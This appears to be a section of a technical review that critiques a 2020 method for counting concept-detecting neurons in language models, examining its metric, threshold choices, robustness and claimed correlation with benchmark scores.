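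But only mistakes on sentences in the set can lower a unit's AP. Oikarinen and colleagues count polysemanticity as a case of missing labels, since a description that names one of a unit's triggers leaves out the others. Their tests can detect it because the inputs that have lost their labels remain in the data. The negatives in the 2020 search rarely include a unit's other triggers, and changing the metric would not correct for their absence.

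Output units are also an easy case. Training pushes each of them towards one concept, which it does not do for hidden units, and Oikarinen and colleagues warn against relying too strongly on this comparison for hidden units. In the GPT-2 settings they compared activations and labels token by token, so their results do not show the effect of reducing each sentence to its highest value.

### Resampling the data

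A metric that works on a large dataset can still pick the wrong answer from a small sample. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, derive limits on this error. They assume a finite list of candidate concepts and inputs drawn independently from one source. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the measured score of every candidate then lies within some distance $r$ of its true score, and the candidate with the highest measured score is at most $2r$ worse than the best one. For the ROC area, with $K$ candidates and $n$ inputs, of which a share $\rho$ are positive,

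$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2\rho(1-\rho)\,n}}.$$

The argument also applies to one concept and many candidate units. For the 414,720 units of GPT-2 large at 95% confidence, $r$ is 0.13 with 1,000 sentences of each kind and 0.41 with 100 of each. The guarantee is too loose to be of much use near a threshold of 0.997, because it has to hold for any kind of unit and for all units at once. The actual errors are usually far smaller. The sentences in the 2020 search also do not quite meet the assumptions, since several can come from the same Wikipedia article.

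Yan and colleagues found no such formula for AP. In simulations and on ImageNet, AP's error shrank roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes about four times as many inputs.

They also measured how often the chosen concept changes. They made 100 new datasets by drawing inputs from the original at random with replacement (the bootstrap), and used each dataset to choose a concept for every unit. The table shows how often, on average, a unit's most frequent concept was chosen, for three image models and two methods. The methods are Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect, which gets its concept labels from a model trained on pictures with captions.

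| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-Base |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network Dissection | 79% | 91% | 28% |
| CLIP-Dissect | 67% | 51% | 54% |

Yan and colleagues propose reporting a set of concepts that covers most of the 100 rounds, instead of a single answer. Covering 90% of the rounds took between 1.3 and 7 concepts per unit on average. They also prove a lower bound on the chance that such a set contains the right concept, provided the right concept is on the list and beats all others by a fixed margin. The proof treats the rounds as independent, which is doubtful because they all draw on the same original data. If that data happens to favour a wrong concept, most rounds will favour it too.

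All these experiments are on image models, but the same procedure would work for the 2020 search without running the model again. 100 rounds would take about 22 minutes on a CPU, based on the 13 seconds that Suau and colleagues report for scoring all units on one concept. The winning unit would probably change often, since a large model can have several units with nearly the same AP. This hardly affects the count of acquired concepts, which uses only the best score, but it matters to anyone who wants to say which unit detects chairs.

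### Changing the mix of examples

The bootstrap only resamples the sentences already collected. *Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) measured what happens when the mix of examples changes, using OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for computer code. The concepts are 188 elements of the Python language, such as the `for` loop, and the units are the 147,456 hidden units in the model's MLPs.

For each element, a program generates 720 snippets that contain it in its normal role and 720 that contain the same token in another role, for example as a word in a comment or part of a name. The two groups resemble those for a homograph concept, since the keyword appears in both. The program draws the surrounding code at rates measured in about 250,000 real Python files. For each unit, Wilam then subtracts the average activation in the second group from the average in the first and divides the difference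 by the unit's normal spread on ordinary code. The resulting numbers, one per unit, make up the element's profile.

Generating all the snippets a second time, with new surroundings, gave nearly the same profiles, with a median cosine similarity of 0.986. Wilam uses the distance between the two versions of a profile as the unit of noise. Reweighting the same snippets to change the proportions of names, lengths and other features of the surroundings moved the profiles a median of about 2.3 times as far. Only 4 of the 188 profiles stayed within one unit of noise.

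More examples would not have helped much. In a subset of 31 elements, a median of 56 of the 720 snippets was enough to come very close to the full profile. The effect of the mix remained, and collecting more examples with the same mix does not reduce it. The same reasoning applies to the 2020 search, whose sentences all come from Wikipedia. With 1,000 sentences of each kind, a concept's best-unit score can be quite precise for Wikipedia and still be wrong for newspapers or conversations. Wilam did not use AP and tested only one model, so the factor of 2.3 itself may not carry over.

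The choice of baseline also affected which units stood out. Wilam measures a unit's normal spread separately for different kinds of tokens and positions. With coarser groupings, the top 5% of units kept 73% to 87% of its original members, depending on the grouping. AP doesn't use this spread, but the negative sentences similarly affect which unit scores highest.

Even generated examples were hard to balance. Wilam tried to give both groups the same accompanying code, but for eight compound statements, such as `if` and `while`, some accompanying element was 19 to 68 percentage points more common in one group than in the other. Correcting for this imbalance moved the profile of `for` by about 3 units of noise and the profile of `with` by 5.5. Nobody controlled the accompanying words in the homograph concepts.

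Some of Wilam's results are more encouraging for the idea behind homograph concepts, because they show that the units reflect much more than the token itself. The top 5% of units for `for` as a loop and the top 5% for `for` inside a list expression, where its grammatical role is different, overlap by only about a quarter. The top units from two sets of snippets for the same loop overlap by 87%, compared with 5% expected by chance.

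Wilam also ran the snippets through copies of the network with untrained, random weights. A classifier trained on one layer of MLP units still distinguished the two roles with a median accuracy of 80%, where guessing would give 50%. A similar classifier on the trained model's residual stream was right more than 99% of the time. Random weights pass on some information about which tokens are nearby, which is enough to separate many examples. Running the 2020 search on an untrained GPT-2 would show how many of the 1,641 concepts have a good detector before training.

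## How many concepts ten models acquired

Suau and colleagues ran the search on ten trained models from the public library of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models. The best model acquired 15% of the 1,641 concepts, and the worst acquired less than 2%. The table uses their thresholds of 0.997 for sense concepts and 0.985 for homograph concepts. Its unit counts come from the rule of $9D$ units per block.

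| Model | Parameters | Units | Sense concepts (of 1,344) | Homograph concepts (of 297) | Combined share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoBERTa large, fine-tuned | 355M | 221,184 | 240 (17.9%) | 12 (4.0%) | 15.36% |
| RoBERTa large | 355M | 221,184 | 197 (14.7%) | 15 (5.1%) | 12.92% |
| GPT-2 large | 774M | 414,720 | 202 (15.0%) | 10 (3.4%) | 12.92% |
| XLM | 667M | 221,184 | 125 (9.3%) | 16 (5.4%) | 8.59% |
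| BERT large | 330M | 221,184 | 101 (7.5%) | 17 (5.7%) | 7.19% |
| DistilBERT | 66M | 41,472 | 49 (3.6%) | 17 (5.7%) | 4.02% |
| GPT-2 medium | 345M | 221,184 | 49 (3.6%) | 9 (3.0%) | 3.53% |
| RoBERTa base | 125M | 82,944 | 23 (1.7%) | 11 (3.7%) | 2.07% |
| BERT base | 110M | 82,944 | 14 (1.0%) | 17 (5.7%) | 1.89% |
| GPT-2 small | 117M | 82,944 | 24 (1.8%) | 4 (1.3%) | 1.71% |

DistilBERT has half as many blocks as BERT base and was trained to imitate it. XLM is the English version of a model family built for several languages. Like BERT, it learned to predict hidden tokens.

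The combined share pools both kinds of concept. For GPT-2 large it is

$$\frac{202 + 10}{1{,}641} = 12.92\%.$$

RoBERTa large reaches the same total of 212 concepts with less than half as many parameters. BERT large has the same number of blocks and width, but acquires only 118. Suau and colleagues attribute this gap to RoBERTa's different training procedure and data. The two models also split text into tokens differently. At the smaller size, RoBERTa has almost no advantage, with 34 concepts for RoBERTa base and 31 for BERT base.

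The top scorer, named `roberta-large-mnli` in the library, is a version of RoBERTa large that had already been trained further on MultiNLI, although Suau and colleagues list it as purely pretrained. MultiNLI is a set of sentence pairs, and the task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The model has 43 more sense concepts and 3 fewer homograph concepts than RoBERTa large. Leaving this row out gives a better comparison of pretraining methods, with RoBERTa large and GPT-2 large tied for first place.

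### Sense and homograph concepts rank the models differently

Across the ten models, rank on sense concepts is practically unrelated to rank on homographs (rank correlation −0.06). BERT base acquires the fewest sense concepts but ties with BERT large and DistilBERT for the most homographs, at 17 each. GPT-2 large acquires the second-most sense concepts but only 10 homographs, fewer than any model except the two smaller GPT-2s.

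The combined share hides this disagreement because 82% of the concepts are sense concepts. Homographs make up 17 of the 31 concepts that BERT base acquires, but only 10 of the 212 that GPT-2 large acquires. Averaging the two percentages would give both kinds equal weight. The top of the table would hardly change, except that RoBERTa large would move slightly ahead of GPT-2 large. BERT base would rise from ninth place to seventh.

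Larger models acquire far more sense concepts. The count rises from 14 to 101 between BERT base and BERT large, from 24 to 202 between GPT-2 small and GPT-2 large, and from 23 to 197 between the two sizes of RoBERTa. The number of homographs acquired rises much less, from 4 to 10 in GPT-2 and from 11 to 15 in RoBERTa, and does not rise in BERT.

The numbers in the homograph column are small, so comparing them requires care. Whether BERT large's 17 is clearly better than GPT-2 large's 10 depends on which homographs each model acquired, and Suau and colleagues give individual scores only for GPT-2 large. Suppose BERT large acquired the same 10 as GPT-2 large and 7 more. If the models were equally good, each of those 7 would be equally likely to go to either model, and all 7 would go to the same model less than 2% of the time. But if the models shared no acquired homographs, equally good models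 would produce a split at least as uneven as 17 to 10 about 25% of the time. The difference between 17 and 15 is too small to mean anything.

### Possible reasons for the differences

Suau and colleagues did not run experiments to explain why one model acquires more concepts than another, so the explanations below are hypotheses.

The number of units available to search can't fully explain how many concepts a model acquires. Five of the models have 221,184 units each, yet their totals range from 58 to 252 concepts. DistilBERT has half as many units as BERT base but acquires more than twice as many concepts, 66 against 31. Within a family, models with more units do acquire more sense concepts, but they also have wider vectors and more blocks, and comparing these ten models can't separate the effects.

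DistilBERT's lead over BERT base may come from capital letters. Suau and colleagues used the version of DistilBERT that converts all text to lower case, but versions of BERT that keep capitals. "Council" and "council" therefore start out as different tokens in BERT base but not in DistilBERT. A BERT base unit that responds only to the lower-case form will rank sentences with the capitalised form too low, and about half a dozen such sentences among 1,000 positives are enough for it to miss the threshold of 0.997. This explanation fits DistilBERT's lead of 49 to 14 on sense concepts and its tie with BERT base on homographs. Testing the lower-case version of BERT base would be an easy way to check it.

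Keeping capital letters does not by itself prevent a model from acquiring sense concepts. RoBERTa and GPT-2 also keep them, and their tokenizer treats a word differently depending on whether a space comes before it, but the large versions of both models acquire about 200 sense concepts. Perhaps larger models are more likely to have a unit that responds to every form of a word.

The direction of context plausibly affects how many homographs a model acquires. The three GPT-2 models use only the context to the left of a word. The other seven use context on both sides, and each acquires more homographs than any GPT-2 model. If the ten models were ranked at random, the three GPT-2 models would take the bottom three places once in 120 times. The evidence is weaker than that, because models in the same family share their design and training data and so are not independent.

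RoBERTa base and GPT-2 small are the best pair to compare because they have the same number of blocks and the same width, and they split text into tokens the same way. They acquire almost the same number of sense concepts (23 and 24), but RoBERTa base acquires 11 homographs and GPT-2 small acquires 4. However, they were trained on different data, and only RoBERTa's included Wikipedia.

*Seq vs Seq* (2025) released pairs of models that would allow a fairer test. The models in each pair have the same training data, architecture and training recipe, but one reads in both directions and the other only from left to right. If the two-way model in each pair acquired more homographs, reading direction would be a much more convincing explanation than it is now.

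### How the share depends on the threshold

GPT-2 large's share of 12.92% depends on the threshold, so it does not necessarily mean that the model has no unit for most of the concepts. Suau and colleagues also published the model's best-unit score for every concept, so the share can be calculated at other thresholds. Each row below applies one threshold to both kinds of concept.

| Threshold | Sense concepts | Homograph concepts | Combined share |
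| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 1,316 (98%) | 56 (19%) | 84% |
| 0.95 | 1,216 (90%) | 28 (9%) | 76% |
| 0.985 | about 815 (61%) | 10 (3%) | 50% |
| 0.99 | about 625 (47%) | 6 (2%) | 38% |
| 0.997 | 202 (15%) | 2 (1%) | 12% |

The same model has acquired 84% or 12% of the concepts, depending on the threshold. In RoBERTa large, almost all sense concepts also have a unit above 0.90, so counts at that threshold could hardly distinguish the two models on sense concepts. A threshold of 0.997 leaves plenty of room for differences.

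The published 12.92% was calculated from the bottom row for sense concepts and the 0.985 row for homographs, which makes the gap between the two kinds look smaller than it is. When the 0.985 row is used for both, GPT-2 large acquires 61% of sense concepts and 3% of homographs. Its median best-unit score is 0.989 for sense concepts and about 0.76 for homographs.

Scores are densely packed near the 0.997 threshold. Adding 0.0006 to each of GPT-2 large's sense scores would raise its count from 202 to about 243. Fine-tuning raised RoBERTa large's count by slightly more, from 197 to 240. If RoBERTa's scores are packed as closely, the fine-tuning may have changed the units very little. Suau and colleagues did not publish RoBERTa's individual scores, so one can't tell whether many scores changed a little or a few changed a lot.

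The share can be useful for comparing models, but it counts only the concepts that pass a strict threshold, so it is a poor measure of the proportion of concepts that a model "knows".

### Where the units are and how many each concept has

Suau and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.95 for their charts of layers because 0.997 left too few concepts to show a pattern. They counted a concept as acquired in a layer if at least one unit in that layer reached the threshold, so one concept can count in many layers.

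Early layers acquire more sense concepts than late ones, and the drop is steeper in GPT-2 large than in RoBERTa large. Suau and colleagues take this as a sign that models built to generate text tend to accumulate concepts early, and they compare it with an earlier finding on networks that generate images. Homographs are instead spread across the layers, with few in the first blocks. This makes sense because the word itself is available from the start, while information about its context has to arrive through the attention modules.

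In GPT-2 large, the B layers (the wide middle of the MLP) acquire about 3.5 times as many concepts as the A layers and more than 10 times as many as Aproj or Bproj. Suau and colleagues suggest that A and B, the layers that expand the vector, are better at learning concepts in single units.

The differences are partly due to layer size. A B layer has $4D$ units, an A layer $3D$, and each of the other two $D$. Dividing by the number of units shrinks B's lead over A from a factor of 3.5 to about 2.6, and its lead over Aproj and Bproj from more than 10 to more than 2.5. This correction is rough, because a concept counts only once per layer however many units detect it. B layers still detect more concepts per unit, as one would expect if the nonlinear function in the MLP gives individual units their own role. These ratios do not show that A layers detect more concepts per unit than Aproj and Bproj.

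In *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025) applied the 2020 score to three sizes of Pythia, a newer family of left-to-right models. In the largest, with 12 billion parameters, the units with an AP of at least 0.5 were mostly in the MLPs and were generally more numerous in deeper layers. At a threshold of 0.9, more of the units were in earlier layers, as in the 2020 study.

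With 400 positive and 1,000 negative sentences, a random ranking would score about 0.29, so 0.5 is a low threshold. A unit that responds to a general subject could easily reach it, but reaching 0.9 requires something closer to a detector for one particular word. If this explains the difference between the two groups, the claim that concepts are in the early layers holds for the concepts that are easiest to detect cleanly, and the rest of what a model represents about a subject may well be in deeper layers.

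Suau and colleagues also counted how many units detect each sense concept in RoBERTa large at a threshold of 0.95. The median is 7 units out of 221,184, or 0.003%, and most concepts have fewer than 50. This means that few units detect any given concept well. Suau and colleagues conclude that the models dedicate very specific groups of units to different concepts. "Dedicate" suggests that these units do nothing else, which the counts can't establish because the same unit may detect several concepts.

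Fedzechkina and colleagues found that larger Pythia models had more expert units per concept, even as a share of all units, and that smaller models lost more of these units as the threshold rose. All Pythia models were trained on the same data in the same order, so the difference must come from model size. The 2020 comparison could not establish this because its ten models differ in many other ways.

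### Detecting a word or its meaning

The main objection to the count is that a unit can pass the sense test by responding to a word's spelling, regardless of its meaning. The test requires more than this only for homograph concepts.

A text search could acquire most of the concepts without using the meanings of words. Suppose a program gives a sentence the value 1 if it contains some form of the keyword and 0 otherwise. It would get a perfect score on every sense concept whose negatives don't contain the keyword. It could therefore acquire up to 1,344 of the 1,641 concepts, or 82%, which is more than five times the share of the best model in the table. Stray keywords among the negatives would lower this figure somewhat.

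A strict threshold favours word detectors even more. A unit that responds to furniture in general, for example, would give high values to sentences about tables and beds, and each such sentence among the negatives would lower its score for "chair". At a threshold of 0.997, it may well fail while a unit that responds only to the word "chair" passes, although the furniture unit arguably reflects more of what a chair is.

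The table gives example scores for GPT-2 large. The first two columns show the best-unit score for each sense on its own, and the last shows the score for telling the two senses apart.

| Word and its two senses | First sense | Second sense | First against second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| bird: food, animal | 0.9941 | 0.9995 | 0.6660 |
| Connecticut: river, state | 1.0000 | 0.9998 | 0.7227 |
| inspiration: product of creative work, state of mind | 1.0000 | 0.9998 | 0.4088 |
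| chair: professorship, seat | 0.9956 | 0.9935 | 0.8007 |
| suspension: temporary stop, mixture | 0.9951 | 0.9981 | 0.9972 |

Each sense of "inspiration" has a unit that detects it almost perfectly, but no unit comes close to separating the senses. If the units that pass the sense tests responded to the specific sense, at least one of them should separate the senses better. The low score is not surprising, because the distinction is fine enough that many readers would miss it. The river and the state of Connecticut are easier to tell apart, and a single unit can sometimes separate two senses extremely well, as one does for "suspension".

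The test may slightly undercount the homographs that the models distinguish, because the published list tests each pair of senses in only one direction. For "bird", the food sentences are the positives and the animal sentences are the negatives. A unit with high values for the animal sentences and low values for the food sentences would separate the two senses perfectly, but the search would reject it because it ranks the negatives above the positives. Running every pair in both directions would show how many homographs the count misses for this reason.

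Word form can also distinguish some homographs. In a model that keeps capitals, "China" the country and "china" the porcelain differ by a capital letter, and GPT-2 large scores 0.978 on this pair. A capital should also help with "March" the month and "march" the activity, but the model scores only 0.664 on that pair. The activity may often be capitalized in the names of events, or some labels may be wrong.

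An untrained model provides more evidence for the objection. In *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2025) applied the same score to BLOOM, a family of multilingual models, using 200 senses from the corpus behind the 2020 study. Before training, when the weights of the 560-million-parameter model were still random, the first layer held more of the 500 top-scoring units than any other layer. Riemenschneider and Frank explain that an untrained model can use only the words that sentences have in common. However, the top 500 are only the best units available, and they may score far below 0.997.

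There is also direct evidence that trained models contain many units for word forms. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) counted them in OPT, a family of left-to-right models from Meta with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. The function in the middle of OPT's MLP turns negative values into exact zeros, so a unit is either active or off. The paper classed a unit as a token detector if one to five tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activations, and if it was active at least 95% of the time when any of those tokens occurred.

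The largest model has 5,351 token detectors, which together cover more than 10,000 tokens. Most of these detectors respond to several forms of one word. For example, one is active for "school", "School", "schools" and "schooling", with or without a leading space. Such a unit would be ideal for passing the sense test for "school" at 0.997.

The number of detectors generally grows with model size, although the 350-million-parameter model, which applies normalisation at a different point in each block, is an exception. Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers mostly encode simple features such as individual words. These are limited in number, so a large model has enough units to dedicate some to them, but there are far too many possible fine shades of meaning for that. This would explain why, in the 2020 table, sense concepts increase so much with size and homographs so little.

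They also found that over 80% of token detectors write a vector to the residual stream that points away from the tokens they detect. This in effect removes the current word from the stream after it has been detected. If GPT-2 does the same, later layers would have less information about the word's form, which might be why they acquire fewer sense concepts. This is a conjecture, because OPT was not one of the ten models and Voita and colleagues did not compute AP.

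Suau and colleagues expected the lower scores on homographs because the task is harder, and they describe separating a homograph's senses with single units as a remaining challenge for pretrained models. They suggest that a homograph may need a group of units, which they did not search for. But they maintain that the models take meaning into account, citing the overlap between concepts as evidence.

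To measure this, they took the top 1% of units for each concept, about 2,212 units in RoBERTa large, and divided the number of units two concepts share by the number that appear in at least one of the two sets. Two random sets of this size would have an overlap of about 0.005. For "chair" as a seat, the closest concept is "table" as furniture, with an overlap of 0.458, followed by "bed" and "cup". For "chair" as a professorship, the closest sense concepts are "fellow", "director" and "administration". If the top units responded only to the word "chair", the two senses should be each other's closest match, but neither is in the other's top five.

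This is good evidence that RoBERTa large represents the difference between the two senses of "chair" somewhere, but it doesn't answer the objection to the count. An overlap of 0.458 means that "chair" and "table" share about 1,390 of their top 2,212 units, and most of these units are probably far below the acquisition threshold. The count depends only on each concept's best unit, so a few units for the word "chair" could get both senses past the threshold while the other 2,200 reflect furniture or universities.

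The sense count is therefore best understood as a measure of how cleanly single units pick out sentences with a particular noun. This property differs a good deal between models, but it is much narrower than knowledge of concepts. The homograph count comes closer to measuring meaning, and by that count the best of the ten models acquires 17 out of 297.

### Later counts

Nobody appears to have repeated the ten-model count on models from 2023 to 2026. Fedzechkina and colleagues come closest, but they report the number of expert units per concept rather than the share of concepts that have at least one. Other later work uses parts of the method for different purposes. For example, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) compares the F1 score of the best single neuron for each feature across Pythia models of different sizes. F1 combines precision and recall at a fixed cut-off.

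*Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) ranks units by AP, as Suau and colleagues proposed, but uses each unit's value at the last token of a sentence instead of its highest value. It selects the top units for each psychological concept, so it doesn't need an acquisition threshold.

Repeating the 2020 study should be computationally feasible. The largest Pythia model has about 1.66 million units by the 2020 rule, four times as many as GPT-2 large, and storing a score for each unit and concept would take about 10 gigabytes. Comparing the three Pythia sizes would also avoid the differences in training data that make the 2020 table hard to interpret.

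## Whether the count tracks benchmark performance

Suau and colleagues claim that concept expertise tracks how well a model does on ordinary language tasks. If so, one could rank models without fine-tuning each one on labelled examples for every task. Their main evidence is an average squared correlation of 0.833 between the count and published benchmark scores. This figure comes from at most five models, and they chose the acquisition thresholds to maximize the correlation.

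### Choosing the thresholds

The scores come from GLUE and SQuAD. GLUE is a collection of tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether two questions mean the same thing, and its overall score is the average of the task scores. SQuAD tests whether a model can answer questions about a passage, and version 2.0 adds questions that the passage does not answer.

For each score, Suau and colleagues computed $r^2$, the share of the variation between models that a straight line through the points accounts for. They then looked for the threshold with the highest average $r^2$ over all $T$ scores, separately for sense and homograph concepts:

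$$\gamma^\star = \arg\max_{0.5 \le \gamma < 1}\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} r^2(\mathcal{X}_\gamma, s_j),$$

where $s_j$ holds the models' scores on task $j$. The search gave 0.997 for sense concepts and 0.985 for homographs. The thresholds therefore do not come from any view of how good a detector has to be.

They compared the count with two other predictors: the number of parameters and the models' scores on the other tasks. The table shows the $r^2$ of each predictor for a few of the scores.

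| Score to predict | Models | Parameters | Other tasks (average) | Concept expertise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall GLUE score | 5 | 0.361 | 0.871 | 0.892 |
| STS-B (sentence similarity) | 5 | 0.000 | 0.490 | 0.401 |
| SQuAD 1.1 | 4 | 0.899 | 0.840 | 0.850 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 3 | 0.961 | 0.752 | 0.937 |
| Average of all 17 scores | 3 to 5 | 0.408 | 0.826 | 0.833 |

The count has a higher $r^2$ than the other tasks do for 12 of the 17 scores, but its average lead is only 0.007. The search also fitted the count's thresholds to these same scores, an advantage the other tasks lacked. The count's lead over model size looks far more convincing, except on both versions of SQuAD, where size has the higher $r^2$.

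### Repeating the calculation

The published tables are enough to check the GLUE figure.

| Model | Parameters | Combined share | Homographs acquired | GLUE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT base | 110M | 1.89% | 17 | 78.3 |
| DistilBERT | 66M | 4.02% | 17 | 76.8 |
| BERT large | 330M | 7.19% | 17 | 80.5 |
| XLM | 667M | 8.59% | 16 | 83.1 |
| RoBERTa large | 355M | 12.92% | 15 | 88.5 |

With $x$ for the combined share and $y$ for the GLUE score,

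$$r^2 = \frac{\left(\sum (x-\bar x)(y-\bar y)\right)^2}{\sum (x-\bar x)^2 \sum (y-\bar y)^2} = \frac{74.13^2}{72.57 \times 84.87} = 0.892,$$

which matches the published value. The next table repeats the calculation with one model left out at a time.

| Model left out | $r^2$ with the count | $r^2$ with parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0.89 | 0.36 |
| BERT base | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| DistilBERT | 0.91 | 0.17 |
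| BERT large | 0.91 | 0.38 |
| XLM | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| RoBERTa large | 0.72 | 0.96 |

Without RoBERTa large, the count's correlation with GLUE score falls to 0.72 and that of model size rises to 0.96, so the count correlates better than size only when this one model is included. RoBERTa large has about half as many parameters as XLM but a higher score and a higher count. No other pair of models gives such strong evidence for the count over size.

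This also helps explain the SQuAD exception, because the table has no SQuAD scores for XLM, the model whose size is most misleading.

The claim was about ranking models, and the count and the number of parameters predict the GLUE ranking equally well. Of the ten pairs among the five models, each predictor puts one in the wrong order. The count misorders BERT base and DistilBERT, and the number of parameters misorders RoBERTa large and XLM.

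Raw parameter count is also a weak baseline, because doubling a small model usually matters more than adding the same number of parameters to a large one. Using the logarithm of the parameter count instead raises the $r^2$ with GLUE from 0.36 to 0.53. The number of units in the search, which can be counted without any sentences, reaches 0.61. Both are well below 0.89, but the gap is smaller than the published comparison suggests.

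### Better models acquired fewer homographs

Across the five models, the number of homographs acquired falls as the GLUE score rises. The correlation is −0.96 ($r^2$ = 0.92), and its $r^2$ is higher than that of the combined count. Squaring removes the sign, so choosing the threshold with the highest $r^2$ can select one at which higher-scoring models acquire fewer concepts. This happens with the overall GLUE score at a threshold of 0.985.

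The combined share still rises with GLUE because most of its concepts are sense concepts. Sense concepts alone have an $r^2$ of 0.89, so the homographs add nothing to the fit. Suau and colleagues speculate that models would generalize better if their units could separate homographs. The results from these five models don't support that, but they aren't much evidence against it either, since the homograph counts range only from 15 to 17.

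The part of the count that correlates with GLUE scores is therefore the part where a unit can qualify by detecting word forms. The relationship may still be real, since larger and better-trained models may well have cleaner word detectors. But the correlation cannot show that good models do well *because* they have units for meanings.

### What five points can show

If the counts and scores of five models were unrelated and normally distributed, their $r^2$ would still average 0.25, and it would reach 0.833 or more about 3% of the time. The average would be 0.33 with four models and 0.5 with three. The $r^2$ of 0.937 for SQuAD 2.0 comes from three models, and unrelated data would do at least as well 16% of the time.

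Fisher's transformation, a standard approximation, gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.02 to 0.99 for an $r^2$ of 0.833 on five points. Averaging over 17 scores does little to narrow the interval, because every score comes from the same five models. Three of them, the two BERTs and DistilBERT, are also closely related.

The 3% assumes a threshold fixed in advance. Trying many thresholds and keeping the best makes a high $r^2$ more likely by chance. If the search amounted to five independent attempts, the 3% would become about 14%. The effective number of attempts is hard to know because neighbouring thresholds give similar counts, but correcting for the search can only raise the 3%.

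Suau and colleagues checked the thresholds by splitting the tasks at random into a 60% reference set and a 40% test set, choosing a threshold on each, and repeating this ten times. The two thresholds typically differed by 0.0004 for sense concepts and 0.0028 for homographs. They conclude that the thresholds carry over to new tasks.

This is a weak check because both sets contain the same five models, and scores on different GLUE tasks are correlated, with an average $r^2$ of 0.826. A threshold that happens to suit these models on one half of the tasks will probably suit them on the other half too. Only models left out of the search could show whether the threshold is overfitted to these five. The check also compares the thresholds themselves, not how well a threshold from one half predicts scores in the other.

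Even 0.0004 is not negligible near 0.997, where GPT-2 large's scores are densely packed.

### The missing models and the mixed scores

The comparison leaves out five of the ten models, namely the three GPT-2s, RoBERTa base, and the RoBERTa large further trained on MultiNLI. GPT-2 large would be especially useful to add because it has the same combined share as RoBERTa large but a different design and training method. The straight line fitted to the five published points predicts a GLUE score of 87.6 for GPT-2 large.

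For RoBERTa base, which acquired only 2.07% of the concepts, the line gives 76.5, slightly below DistilBERT. That is very likely too low, because RoBERTa base generally does better than BERT large on GLUE tasks after fine-tuning. If RoBERTa base scored 83.1, the same as XLM, the $r^2$ for six models would drop to 0.57.

The published scores are not fully comparable. Suau and colleagues took them from the models' reference papers and do not say whether they come from development sets, whose answers are public, or from test sets. DistilBERT's scores are probably for the development set and the others' for the test set. DistilBERT scores 90.7 on STS-B, against 87.1 for BERT base and 87.6 for BERT large, and a smaller model trained to imitate BERT base would be unlikely to beat both on the same evaluation.

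The overall GLUE scores also use two different formulas. DistilBERT's 76.8 is the plain average of nine task scores, including 89.2 for QQP, the task about pairs of questions. The other models' overall scores can be reproduced only by first averaging the two measures for each task that has two, which lowers their QQP scores from about 90 to about 81. Using DistilBERT's formula for all five models reduces the $r^2$ from 0.89 to 0.84. The correlation remains, but the drop is larger than the 0.007 that separates the count from the other tasks.

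The follow-up, published at ICML in 2022, omits the count, the tuned thresholds and the benchmark correlation. Suau and colleagues still ranked units by average precision, but concentrated on steering the text that GPT-2 medium and large generate. They don't explain why they left out the earlier claim. It may not have fitted the new topic, so the omission is not a retraction, but they also did not test the claim on more models.

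### Selective units in image networks

Researchers had already argued over whether networks with more selective units perform better. In *Network Dissection*, Bau and colleagues found that image networks with more concept detectors did better at recognising actions. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) point out in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* that those networks also differed in depth and total number of units. If a fixed fraction of units is selective, bigger networks will have more selective units whether or not those units improve performance. The 2020 comparison counts concepts instead of units, but it has the same weakness because larger models within a family acquire more concepts.

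Morcos and colleagues tested the importance of selective units directly. They measured a unit's *class selectivity* as

$$\frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}},$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation for its favourite class of pictures and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average for all other classes. They then set one unit at a time to zero and recorded how much the network's error grew. In a small network for handwritten digits, selectivity and damage were almost unrelated (rank correlation 0.095). In a network for the CIFAR-10 picture set, removing the more selective units did *less* damage (−0.428), mostly because of the early layers.

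Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that averaging accuracy over all classes hides the effect of removing a unit. When they removed a unit that responded to beds from a network that sorts pictures into 365 kinds of place, overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and 15 points on bedrooms. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Removing a more selective unit tended to cause a larger drop in the worst-affected class.

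The two results are compatible, as Zhou and colleagues say. A detector can matter a lot for its own concept but barely affect an average score. Hundreds of detectors together could still improve performance, but having one for "chair" would barely change a model's score on a broad benchmark such as GLUE.

Zhou and colleagues also trained a version of the network with batch normalization, a method that rescales activations during training. This version was about as accurate as the original, but removing single units reduced its accuracy on individual classes less. Two equally capable networks can therefore differ in how much information their single units hold, and a count of good detectors could differ between them too.

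In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) changed selectivity during training instead of removing units afterwards. They added a term to the training objective that rewarded or penalised class selectivity, and trained 20 networks with different random seeds for each setting. In ResNet18, a penalty lowered average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. A stronger penalty lowered selectivity to 0.12 without reducing accuracy below its level with no penalty. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy at every strength they tried, to about 25% at one of the strongest.

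Leavitt and Morcos tested whether the penalised networks had only moved their class information from single units to combinations of units. They looked for the most selective combinations and found that these had become less selective too. Good performance therefore did not require selectivity in these networks.

These experiments concern image classifiers, and class selectivity differs from average precision (AP). A unit with a value of 1.1 on every picture of one class and 1.0 on all others would have a perfect AP but a selectivity of only 0.05. Morcos and colleagues also say they did not test selectivity for features that are not classes, and most of the 1,641 word concepts are closer to features than to classes. The results don't refute the 2020 correlation, but they make it risky to assume that more or better detectors mean a better model.

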